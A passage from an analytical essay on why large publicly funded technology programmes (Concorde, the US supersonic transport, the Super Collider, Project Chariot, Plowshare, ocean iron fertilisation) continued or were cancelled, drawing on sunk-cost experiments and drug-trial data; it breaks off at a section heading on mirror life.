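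Concorde supported up to 21,000 British jobs, including 9,000 in Bristol, where Benn was a member of parliament. Finishing the aircraft cost roughly £6,000 to £8,000 per job if it saved all of them, and more if it saved fewer. A government worried about unemployment might have thought this worthwhile. Benn also said that work containing "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" deserved respect, which is closer to a sunk-cost argument.

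The manufacturers thought there would be enough passengers for 130 Concordes by the early 1980s. Airlines held 76 options when Benn left office in 1970, but by 1974 only British Airways and Air France had placed firm orders, for a total of nine aircraft. The government estimated that Britain would lose money on production even if the manufacturers sold 100.

In July the prime minister and the French president agreed to finish the 16 aircraft but made no commitment to build more. Britain's costs by then were about £880 million in March 1974 prices, a broader total that includes production and work at government laboratories (Hansard, 1974). Concorde's supporters saved the aircraft already under way but did not get the much larger programme they wanted. Describing Concorde only as a programme that survived leaves out the two governments' decision not to expand it, even though they had already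 spent a great deal on it.

### Why Congress stopped the American aircraft

President Kennedy committed the United States to a supersonic airliner in June 1963, shortly after Pan American took options on six Concordes. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history written in the 1970s and sympathetic to the project's critics, reports that the research institute that produced his market estimates had found no economic justification for the programme. Kennedy told Congress that the country might have to redirect or end the project if engineers could not solve the technical problems, the aircraft proved uneconomic, or the public would not tolerate its sonic boom.

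All three problems had appeared by 1969. Boeing had won the contract with a design whose wings could swing back in flight, but the machinery proved too heavy. The replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's limit, and a heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom. In a 1964 test, the government had flown jets that produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months, at lower pressures than the new design would produce. More than 15,000 residents complained, and only 73 percent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

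President Nixon ordered two reviews of the aircraft when he took office in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and a panel led by Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the aircraft in writing but supported it after the decision, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." The administration tried to keep the reports confidential.

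The government's outside experts advised stopping the American supersonic transport program, but officials and politicians resisted them. Jamieson worried about the opposite case, in which officials find it hard to resist the experts on a new technology. The constituency that mattered was mainly Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration, and Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, the two senators from Washington State, where Boeing was based. Garwin testified that when Boeing missed a specification, the agency issued an easier one. The senators sat on committees that controlled billions of dollars, so they could do favours for colleagues or retaliate against them.

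These methods worked while few people were following the program. In 1969 Congress approved the money by a wide margin, even though some of the adverse reviews had become public. During 1970 environmental groups made the aircraft an election issue, and fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, opposed it. The Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts their state could expect. The economist George Eads replied with a map showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it would receive. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes does not work once an issue has national attention.

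In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove $289.9 million for the supersonic transport (SST), according to Voteview (1970), a database of congressional votes. A compromise continued funding until March 1971. The House then narrowly voted to end it, and on 24 March the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* notes that the administration, labour and industry had all pressed senators to keep the funding. NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance* reported that Nixon was telephoning wavering senators himself.

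*The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew support mainly because it had other priorities. The economy was weak, the budget was tight, and expert testimony suggested that the aircraft was premature and barely economic. The environmental campaign drew attention to the project, whose cost then made it hard to defend.

The American government had spent about $864 million by then, or £360 million at the exchange rate of the time. Britain had spent about £400 million on developing Concorde when Benn published his figures three years later. Inflation makes the comparison inexact, but the two governments made opposite decisions after spending roughly the same amount.

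### What Congress had heard about ozone

Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could destroy much of the ozone layer. His paper cannot have caused the cancellation, because it appeared in *Science* in August 1971, more than four months after the Senate vote.

Congress had heard a different claim about ozone, concerning water vapour. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic aircraft could increase the water in their part of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent. He said this might warm the surface, form clouds and destroy some ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald testified that the lost ozone could cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Kurlander recounts that some legislators doubted him because he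 also studied UFOs, although many reputable scientists endorsed his assessment.

Chatham and Huddle (1971) were sceptical in *The Supersonic Transport*, a Library of Congress study with the same title as the later history. They argued that thunderstorms carried far more water into the stratosphere than the aircraft would, and noted that stratospheric moisture had risen by about half in five years without an obvious loss of ozone.

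Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, describes how he came to the subject at a government meeting in Boulder in March 1971. The scientists there were mainly discussing water vapour. Two of them had added nitrogen oxides to their paper as an afterthought and calculated that a large fleet of supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 1.8 percent. Johnston noticed that their value for one reaction rate was 10,000 times too high. He repeated the calculation with the correct value and a new measurement of another reaction, and got a reduction of 49 percent. He asked the panel to declare nitrogen oxides a potentially important variable, but it voted against him.

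Johnston's warning reached the public before his paper did. The Battle Creek Enquirer reported it in May, while the Senate was considering a House attempt to revive the aircraft. The Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37, a much wider margin than in March. Johnston may have influenced the vote, but the Enquirer also reported that Senator Allen Ellender, who favoured the aircraft, planned to vote against it because he feared that a filibuster would delay a $7 billion emergency spending bill.

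The science remained unsettled for years. Models predicted that nitrogen oxides from the aircraft would reduce ozone, then from 1977 that they would increase it, and from October 1980 that they would reduce it after all. Congress therefore stopped the aircraft without a reliable finding about ozone. The evidence about noise was much better. Besides the results from Oklahoma City, Congress had Garwin's estimate that one supersonic transport would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. (He was comparing 125 decibels with 108, and a difference of 17 decibels is a factor of about 50 in sound power.)

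### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States had already abandoned a more expensive aircraft, a bomber that would use a nuclear reactor to stay airborne far longer than any fuel tank allowed. The Air Force began work on it in 1946. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the programme after it ended in March 1961. The government had spent $1,040 million over 15 years, and nobody had flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype.

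The programme had many supporters who stood to lose if it was cancelled. General Electric worked on one type of engine in Ohio, and Pratt & Whitney worked on another in Connecticut. Convair in Texas and Lockheed in Georgia designed airframes, and the programme also used government facilities in Tennessee and Idaho. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission each paid about half the cost.

The aircraft's purpose kept changing. The Air Force planned a weapon system in 1955 and cancelled it in 1956, but the engine work continued as experimental development. In 1958 the Air Force asked for designs for a bomber that could stay in the air and launch missiles, and by 1960 Convair was designing an aircraft to demonstrate nuclear propulsion. These changes are consistent with a constituency looking for new reasons to continue, but the GAO blamed much of the instability on the Defense Department,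 which once took more than two years to make a decision that the Atomic Energy Commission had requested. The commission complained that it might develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then learn that the military had no requirement for one.

Meanwhile, other weapons had taken over the aircraft's intended job: ballistic missiles could reach the Soviet Union without a crew, and ordinary bombers could fly much farther than in 1946. President Kennedy ended the programme two months after taking office, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. The constituency had kept the research going for 15 years, but the aircraft never entered use.

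### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in an 87-kilometre underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. Congress ended it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Particle physicists, the contractors, the Texas delegation and President Clinton all wanted to continue the project, but the House voted by about two to one to cancel it.

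When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, it was trying to reduce the deficit, and the collider's estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion. The government had expected large foreign contributions, but most of them never arrived. Physicists in other fields also testified against the collider, partly because they feared for their own budgets.

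The collider's political support had narrowed years earlier, in 1988, when the government chose Texas as the site. About half the states had competed to host it, and until then their representatives had a reason to favour it. Contracts spread across the country made up for only part of the lost support.

### What separates Concorde from the others

| Programme and decision | Spent by then | Foreign partner | Military customer | Outcome |
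|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | $1.04 billion | None | Air Force | Cancelled |
| American supersonic transport, 1971 | $0.86 billion | None | None | Cancelled |
| Concorde, 1974 | £0.4 billion (British development only) | France, by treaty | None | 16 aircraft finished |
| Super Collider, 1993 | $2 billion | No major partner | None | Cancelled |

Concorde was the only one of these programmes with a treaty, which may help explain why it continued. A cancelled programme's workers can lobby their own government, but they usually can't make it pay another country for cancelling. Britain also could not easily overrule the French government, which had proposed building three more aircraft in February 1974. The American space station supports this explanation a little. It had partners in Europe, Japan and Canada, and in June 1993 it survived in the House by one vote, a day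 before the House voted heavily against the Super Collider. But it also had the support of a powerful agency and contractors in many states, so its foreign partners were not its only advantage.

The two supersonic airliners differed in other ways too. Six Concordes had flown by March 1974, whereas the American money was still for building prototypes, and production costs were still to come. Congress could remove a single project from the budget against the president's wishes, and Nixon would have continued the American program if the decision had been his alone. In Britain, ministers decided, and when a member asked Benn for a free vote on Concorde, he said that it was not his to grant. So the comparison does not show that a treaty would have saved the American aircraft, or that Britain would have cancelled Concorde without one.

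Spreading contracts cannot explain why some programmes continued and others were cancelled, since all four did it. Rising costs don't explain it either. Concorde continued even though its costs grew faster than the Super Collider's, after allowing for inflation. Early estimates for its development were between £150 million and £170 million.

A military customer helps keep a program going if it needs the technology and has nothing better. The Navy has kept Trident because submarines need missiles, but the Air Force had other ways to deliver a bomb besides the nuclear aircraft. A rival technology can end a program or help start one. Missiles made the nuclear aircraft unnecessary, while fear of Concorde was one of the main reasons the American supersonic transport began. By 1969 one of Nixon's panels had concluded that the threat from Concorde was not materialising, which removed much of that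 reason.

### Famous survivors and late cancellations

Concorde is so well known as a project that should have been cancelled that some people call the sunk-cost error the "Concorde fallacy". Choosing examples because they are known for continuing makes momentum look stronger than it is. Suppose that 90 of 100 large programmes have a strong constituency and ten do not, and that 30 percent of each group survive. Someone who studied only the survivors would find 27 with a strong constituency and three without. Constituencies would seem to keep programmes alive, although in this invented example they make no difference to survival.

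A fair test would start with every programme approved in a given period, record its supporters and expected costs at approval, and follow it to completion or cancellation. A list of famous survivors would overstate how often programmes continue. A list of expensive cancellations would have the opposite bias, and would also leave out programmes that officials stopped so early that hardly anyone noticed.

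Cancellations seem to come late partly because people mostly remember the expensive ones, and a programme has to last for years before it can waste a billion dollars. Some delay is also reasonable, because engineers often have to try a design to learn that it will fail. After winning the contract, Boeing needed about another year of work to establish that its swinging wing was too heavy.

A constituency can further delay cancellation. The American supersonic transport lasted about two years after Nixon received two unfavourable reviews, and keeping them confidential helped it survive. New governments often reconsidered whether to continue a program, perhaps because they had not made the original decision and had less need to defend it. Experiments on sunk costs have tested this explanation. Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft soon after taking office, and Labour tried to stop Concorde within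 weeks of winning in 1964. But Nixon and Clinton were also new to office when they backed projects that Congress later cancelled.

Old projects are also hard to cancel for the same sound reason that Leuna kept running once it was built. Only future costs matter to the decision, and these usually shrink as the work proceeds. The case for cancelling therefore weakens each year unless the projected total cost rises faster than the government spends, as it did with the Super Collider. After $2 billion of work, the remaining cost was at least $8 billion, nearly twice the original estimate for the whole machine.

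## Experiments and company data on abandoning failing projects

Histories of large programmes can't show how much past spending influenced the people in charge. The money already spent on Concorde, for example, also left less work to pay for, which was a separate reason to continue. In an experiment, researchers can invent a project and vary how much participants have already put into it. Most of these experiments study escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. If people do this readily, a research constituency has a reason besides its salaries to press for a project to continue, and officials may be easier to persuade.

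### Staw's investment exercise

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would get extra development money, and the rest read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

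Students put the most money into the chosen line when it was failing and they had picked it themselves. Staw argued that people spend more to justify their earlier decision. A student who picked consumer products may also have had more faith in them from the start, but that should have raised spending after good results too.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's exercise to 365 people, enough for a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. Participants put more money into whichever product line was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The combination of responsibility and bad results explained essentially none of the variation in spending (partial eta squared = 0.000, *p* = 0.704).

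Białek and colleagues left out one step of the original experiment, in which Staw asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their choice. The omission could have removed the effect if people become committed to a decision by defending it in writing. Laboratory directors defend their programmes in writing in every budget request, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

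*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Because one replication failed and another only partly succeeded, Staw's experiment is weak evidence that new governments cancel projects more readily because they did not start them.

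### The nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked college students in Ohio and Oregon about a company working on an aircraft that radar could not detect. A rival had just started selling one that was much faster and more economical. Some students read that the company's $10 million project was 90 percent finished, and others read that it had not begun. The table shows how many students in each group would spend the money.

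| Whose company | State of the project | Money still needed | Would go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 90% finished | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| The student's own | Not started | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The student's own | Not started | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else's | 90% finished | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Someone else's | Not started | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

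The difference between 85 and 17 percent probably overstates the effect of sunk costs. In the first version, $1 million finishes a $10 million aircraft, while in the second it has to pay for a whole one. Arkes and Blumer noticed that students might expect a $1 million aircraft to be shoddy, so they raised the price to $10 million and got the same result. But students starting from nothing then had to pay ten times as much as students who only had to finish. Neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the final product constant, so some students may have thought $1 million was a good price for finishing a nearly complete aircraft.

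Past spending had almost as large an effect when the company was someone else's. The gap was 59 percentage points, compared with 68 when students imagined running the company themselves. This suggests that outside reviewers may also be influenced by sunk costs, although Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

In another experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students how likely the aircraft was to succeed financially. Students with a nearly finished project put the chance at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent for students who had not started. They could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or developed after people had decided to. Either way, researchers who overstate their technology's prospects may believe what they are saying.

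Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and people with discounts used about 3.3. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season. This is modest evidence, since each group had fewer than 20 people, but it suggests that the effect of sunk costs fades with time.

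Their explanation was that people don't want to look wasteful. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman used 659 participants to repeat three later studies of this idea by Arkes, and replicated the results of two.

### The average effect

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. They measured the sunk-cost effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The average effect was 0.50 overall and 0.44 for decisions about whether to continue a project (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62).

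If willingness to continue follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means that a random person with sunk costs would be more willing to continue than a random person without them about 62 percent of the time. If sunk costs had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Arkes and Blumer's original aircraft result converts to a *d* of about 1.9, so the effect in the best-known experiment was roughly four times the average.

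Even 0.44 may overstate the effect of sunk costs alone. Roth and colleagues warn that studies of continuing a project often mix sunk costs with other influences, such as a wish to complete things. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews the many determinants of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years, and sunk costs are only one of them.

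The evidence is more mixed when people make actual choices. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery and then let them exchange it for a better one. Most did, but 23 percent kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people showed the sunk cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in a behavioural task.

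Scientists usually put years of work into a project, while someone else provides the money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated earlier experiments that had found a weaker sunk cost effect for time than for money. With 821 participants, they again found a difference in the first experiment. Scientists may therefore be less influenced by the years they have spent on a project than funders are by the money they have spent.

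Students are also a poor substitute for laboratory directors. Roth and colleagues found the sunk-cost effect especially strong among students and young people, which suggests that experiments on students exaggerate it for senior officials. But they found no sign that training in economics protects people against it. Arkes and Blumer had tested this by asking economics students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for. About a third chose the more expensive trip even though they expected to enjoy it less, about the same share as among students who had never taken economics.

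A bigger difference is that nobody in these experiments will lose a job or an institute if the imaginary aircraft is cancelled. Directors might, which could make them more reluctant to stop. Meyer (2012) also points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that the experiments usually describe a simple project at one moment. Because the participants don't belong to a constituency, company data are needed to see what happens when the decision-makers belong to one.

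### Lenders with bad loans

Banks face a similar decision when they must choose whether to commit more money to a borrower in trouble. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined actual commercial lending decisions and found less escalation when the bank monitored decision-makers more closely or replaced them. This supports Staw's idea better than the recent replications do, although a bank may replace a decision-maker for reasons that also affect what happens to the loan.

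As a side effect of the safeguards, some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would lead the bank to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. A research funder could create the same problem by promising to review any project that reports poor progress, because the people running a project can avoid the review by reporting good progress.

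Managers can also make the opposite mistake and drop a project that would have worked. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past mistakes of persisting with a failing project and of abandoning a promising one had different effects on escalation in the next project. A rule that makes stopping easier will cause more premature cancellations unless it also improves the information behind the decision.

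### Cancer drugs at small and large firms

In a 2004 working paper, Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein came closer to testing the effect of a constituency. They followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded firms had put into human trials between 1990 and 2002. Some of the firms were large and established, while others were small, had never brought a drug to market, and often had only one viable candidate.

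Drug trials have three main phases. Phase I tests mainly for safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. Small firms were more likely than large ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

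Small firms advanced more of their drugs and then failed more often in Phase II, which suggests that they set a lower bar. Weaker drugs alone would not explain this pattern, because small firms applying the same standard should have advanced fewer of them. Stronger drugs could explain the higher rate of advancement, but those drugs should then have done better in Phase II.

Guedj and Scharfstein blamed a conflict between managers and shareholders. Suppose the next trial costs *C*, a successful drug is worth *V*, and the chance of success is *p*. Shareholders gain from continuing only if *p* is greater than *C* / *V*. But a manager whose firm would close without the drug also places a value *B* on the firm's survival, and so prefers to continue if *p* is greater than (*C* − *B*) / *V*. With invented figures of $30 million for the trial, $300 million for a success and $15 million for survival,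 shareholders would want to stop if the chance of success were below 10 percent, but the manager would want to stop only if it were below 5 percent.

Suppose that large and small firms each have 100 drugs, and that the two sets are equally promising. Large firms advance their best 40, and 12 succeed. Small firms also advance their best 40, with the same result, plus another 40 whose chances lie between 5 and 10 percent, of which three succeed. The small firms have advanced twice as many drugs, but their success rate is 19 percent, compared with 30 percent for the large firms. Guedj and Scharfstein found this kind of pattern.

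They also found that the pattern was stronger among small firms with large cash reserves. A firm that is short of cash has to persuade investors to pay for the next trial, while one with plenty can continue without asking anyone. This fits the idea that managers were protecting their firms, and suggests that a research institute with a large endowment may be harder to stop than one that must apply for grants.

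Small firms may have advanced weak drugs for other reasons. They had less experience and may have misread early results. Their scientists may also have believed in the drug more strongly, since many founders start a company because of one idea. Guedj and Scharfstein could not assign drugs to firms at random, and their data cover one disease area and end in 2002. Still, the managers in their study had their own jobs at stake, so the comparison provides better evidence than the experiments do that depending on a single project makes an organisation slower to drop it.

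### How drug trials make stopping routine

Drug companies nevertheless often abandon projects. The American trade association BIO and its partners put the share of drugs that enter human trials but never win approval at 92 percent for 2011 to 2020. Phase II was the hardest to pass, with 29 percent of drugs moving on to Phase III.

These figures show that an industry full of specialists with careers and money at stake can abandon most of what it starts. They don't prove that firms stop at the right time. BIO's data also show that about four in ten drugs that reached Phase III failed there, after the firms had paid for the most expensive trials. Three features of drug development help explain how firms give up so many projects.

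Before a late-stage trial begins, the company specifies its analysis and its endpoint, the result it will judge the drug by, such as how long patients live. This makes it harder to rescue a disappointing drug by finding some other measure on which it did well. In many large trials, a committee independent of the company reviews the interim results and can recommend stopping if the drug is causing harm or has little chance of working. The bank lenders could delay intervention by keeping a rating high, but a company can't delay as easily when someone else reviews the data.

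A company can't sell a drug without regulators' approval, however sincerely its staff believe in it, so managers who expect a refusal have a reason to stop sooner. Regulators can also halt a trial that looks unsafe.

Large companies also work on many drugs at once. When one fails, they can move its scientists and budget to another, so cancelling a project need not threaten the people who work on it. Jane Long and Dane Scott have recommended that geoengineering institutions likewise study several options.

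The portfolio probably matters most early in development. Regulators can stop a company from testing a dangerous drug, but they don't usually force it to abandon a safe one that looks unpromising after Phase I. The company makes that decision, and Guedj and Scharfstein found that small firms advanced more drugs than large ones at this stage. A funder who copied only the formal rules of drug trials could miss the stage at which dependence on one project has the most influence.

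How managers frame the decision may also matter. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that more people end the radar-proof aircraft project when the story presents ending it as taking action. One explanation is that people want to do something after bad news. If so, an automatic end date could partly backfire, because officials would have to act to renew the project, and it would end if they did nothing. The date would still give them a set time to review the evidence.

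### From continuing to lobbying

In all of the experiments, participants decided whether to spend an imaginary budget and had no chance to lobby anyone. A laboratory director usually has to persuade a government to spend, which takes political effort as well as reluctance to stop. The experiments therefore provide evidence about a motive for the second of the four steps, pressure to continue the research, but little evidence about pressure for use.

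In the drug industry, as at Leuna, continuing a project is hard to separate from pressing for its use. A small company can live on its investors' money for a while, but it survives only if someone eventually sells its drug or buys the company. So, unlike many publicly funded researchers, the managers Guedj and Scharfstein studied had a financial interest in their drugs eventually being used, although a regulator could still refuse to approve them.

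Supporters of a project can exploit other people's reluctance to waste money even if they don't share it. Arkes and Blumer quote two senators who defended an unfinished waterway in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste what the government had already spent. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected the argument to persuade people. A nuclear industry executive was more candid about wanting companies to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, because after that, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us".

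Roth and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's willingness to continue a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. Supporters of a technology would therefore have a stronger sunk-cost argument once they had persuaded someone to start building.

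## Research that found reasons not to use a technology

Research can also find a problem serious enough to rule out a technology, and supporters of solar geoengineering research often give this as a reason to fund it. A programme's own scientists are well placed to find such a problem because they know the technology best, but they may also have the most to lose by reporting it. So it matters who found the problem and who paid them. People can also easily credit a finding with stopping a technology that failed for another reason.

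### Project Chariot

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved a programme, later named Plowshare, to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's official history, *Plowshare Program*, the director of the Livermore laboratory proposed the first conference on the idea, and Edward Teller soon pressed for larger budgets. One early project, Chariot, would have dug a harbour at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska. By November 1960 the planners wanted one 200-kiloton explosion for the harbour and four 20-kiloton explosions for a channel to the sea. The nearest villages, Point Hope and Kivalina, were 32 and 41 miles away, and their Inupiat residents hunted in the area.

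Hardly anyone needed the harbour. The sea there freezes for months each year, and the planners did not find the private investors they had hoped for. Supporters then presented Chariot mainly as an experiment in digging with nuclear explosives.

The AEC and other agencies carried out more than 40 environmental studies around the site between 1959 and 1962, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site*. The University of Alaska's *Look before detonating nukes* says the university took a $107,000 contract for this work in 1959 and showed its enthusiasm by giving Teller an honorary degree that year. The university's researchers included the botanist Leslie Viereck and the zoologist William Pruitt, an authority on caribou.

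Time's *Atomics* explains why people in the Arctic took in so much fallout. Lichens have no roots and take their water and nutrients from the air, so they hold on to fallout that would elsewhere mix with the soil. Caribou eat mostly lichens in winter, and many people in the far north ate mostly caribou. In the summer of 1962, General Electric scientists working for the AEC measured caesium-137, a harmful component of fallout, in the residents of Anaktuvuk Pass, an inland village. The residents carried 421 nanocuries on average, nearly 100 times as much as people in the rest of the United States, although fallout in the village was no heavier than in many other places.

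This caesium came from American and Soviet weapons tests, since nobody ever set off an explosion at the Chariot site. But it meant that even light fallout from digging a harbour could give local people a large dose. The highest reading was 1,230 nanocuries, still below the official limit of 3,000, so an official who trusted the limit could have gone ahead with the harbour.

The Canadian botanist Eville Gorham noticed the same problem as Pruitt. JSTOR Daily's *The Radioactive Reindeer Problem* notes that he found high levels of radioactive material in lichen in 1959. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own *Bioenvironmental Features of the Ogotoruk Creek Area, Cape Thompson, Alaska* also covers radioactivity in the bodies of local people, but the biologists objected to the way AEC officials played down the risk.

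Viereck resigned from the contract in protest in 1961, and the university did not keep him on. Pruitt later wrote that the head of his department censored his final report in February 1962, weakening some conclusions and removing others. He lost his job too. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Obituary for Dr. William O. Pruitt, Jr* (2009) says that other job offers mysteriously stopped coming and that he moved to Canada in 1965. An obituary is likely to favour its subject, but the university acknowledges in its own account that it fired him after he resisted changes to the report and publicly criticised the project. It gave both men honorary doctorates in 1993.

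Viereck kept working on the subject elsewhere. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Work Plan Segment Report* for 1962–63 lists among its objectives a report on radioactive material in lichen, caribou and people.

The biologists assessing the harbour worked for a university, so they were nominally separate from Livermore, which wanted to dig it. But the AEC paid both. Separating assessors from builders may do little good if they share a funder and the assessors' employer wants to keep that funder happy.

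The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) dropped its plan for the harbour in August 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes the decision to strong public opposition and says the AEC also considered information from other Plowshare work. A 1993 government assessment quoted by Wright (1995) attributes it to public pressure and a lack of support from the state. The Los Angeles Times (1992) emphasises the anger of the villagers, some of whom remembered the campaign as the point when they first became a political force. In its 1963 account, however, the AEC was still holding the decision "in abeyance" until it had results from future field experiments.

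On 6 July 1962, a 104-kiloton Plowshare test in Nevada, called Sedan, dug a crater 390 metres wide and almost 100 metres deep. The test probably gave engineers some of the data they had wanted from Chariot, so Chariot was losing its scientific purpose just as opposition was growing.

The research on fallout probably helped to stop Chariot by giving opponents a specific and alarming argument. But Point Hope's village council had objected in 1959, before the biologists reported their results. None of these accounts describes an official concluding that the results ruled out the harbour. If the biologists had kept quiet, the same results might have had much less effect.

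Research into the danger also left some contamination. In August 1962, government geologists brought soil containing fallout to the site from Nevada to study how water would spread the fallout, then buried the soil there. Villagers learned of this 30 years later, after a university researcher found out about it. Officials judged that the remaining radioactivity posed no risk to health, but the government removed the soil in 1993 to reassure people who still hunted nearby.

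### The rest of Plowshare

Plowshare continued for 13 years after Chariot ended and carried out 27 nuclear tests in all. In 1970 a commission studying a new canal across Central America advised the president not to count on nuclear digging. By then, the programme's most promising project was fracturing underground rock to release natural gas. This looks like a constituency finding a new purpose after the old one had failed, although gas companies had been interested from the beginning.

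Plowshare's gas tests worked technically. But by 1974 they had cost about $82 million, and 25 years of production would have recovered only an estimated 15 to 40 percent of that. State agencies worried that the gas would contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and companies were developing ways to fracture rock without nuclear explosives. The government ended the program in 1975.

Experiments by Plowshare's own supporters produced a strong reason to stop, which had at least as much to do with money as with safety. The U.S. Department of Energy nevertheless considers weak support from the public and Congress the most important reason that Plowshare's engineering projects failed. The program's supporters kept the research going for 17 years but never got the technology into commercial use.

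### Iron in the ocean

Plankton in the Southern Ocean and parts of the Pacific have plenty of most nutrients but very little iron. In the late 1980s the oceanographer John Martin proposed that adding iron would make them grow and take up carbon dioxide. To slow climate change, the carbon also has to sink, because carbon in the top few hundred metres can return to the air within years or decades. Carbon that gets below about 1,000 metres usually stays there for a century or more.

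Between 1993 and 2009, scientists added iron to patches of ocean in 13 experiments, mostly with public money. Plankton grew in nearly all of them. Showing that carbon reached the deep sea was much harder, partly because ships often had to leave before the plankton had died off.

The best result came from a German-led experiment in 2004. Scientists fertilised a patch of water inside a rotating eddy, which kept the patch together, and watched it for about five weeks. Victor Smetacek and colleagues reported in 2012 that at least half of the bloom had sunk far below 1,000 metres. But when an Indian and German team fertilised 300 square kilometres in 2009, the amount of sinking carbon did not measurably increase. The water lacked the silicon that diatoms, algae with glassy shells, need to grow, and small animals ate much of what grew instead.

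Researchers also found possible harms. Some diatoms that benefit from iron make domoic acid, a nerve poison that builds up in shellfish. Plankton in a fertilised area may use up nutrients that currents would have carried to plankton elsewhere, which would cancel part of the gain. These findings made the proposal less attractive but did not rule it out, because no experiment was large or long enough to establish how much carbon a full programme would store.

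Governments acted before they had that answer. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. It gave up early in 2008 for lack of money. Later that year, the countries in the London Convention and Protocol, which regulate dumping at sea, agreed that they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, since they knew too little to justify anything else. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked for a similar restriction, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters. Despite this, in 2012 a company on Canada's Pacific coast put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the ocean, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The London Protocol countries adopted a binding version of their 2008 agreement in 2013, but too few ratified it over the following decade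 for it to take effect.

Governments restricted iron fertilisation mainly because of what scientists did not yet know about it. The rules allowed research, but the controversy made it harder. The German government delayed the 2009 experiment for a review when the ship was already at sea, and nobody carried out another open-ocean experiment of that kind for more than a decade.

Interest in fertilisation revived as governments looked for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended more research, including field experiments. A group led by Ken Buesseler of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution has since proposed trials in the north-east Pacific, with better instruments for tracking the carbon as it sinks. In 2003 Buesseler himself had argued, with Philip Boyd, that the early results made fertilisation look unpromising as a way to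 remove carbon on a large scale.

Buesseler's group wants trials, which is different from wanting deployment. He and other ocean scientists had plenty of other work when there was little money for research on iron fertilization, so a need to protect their jobs explains little of its revival. The ambiguous earlier results and the increased need to deal with carbon dioxide explain it better.

### Mirror life

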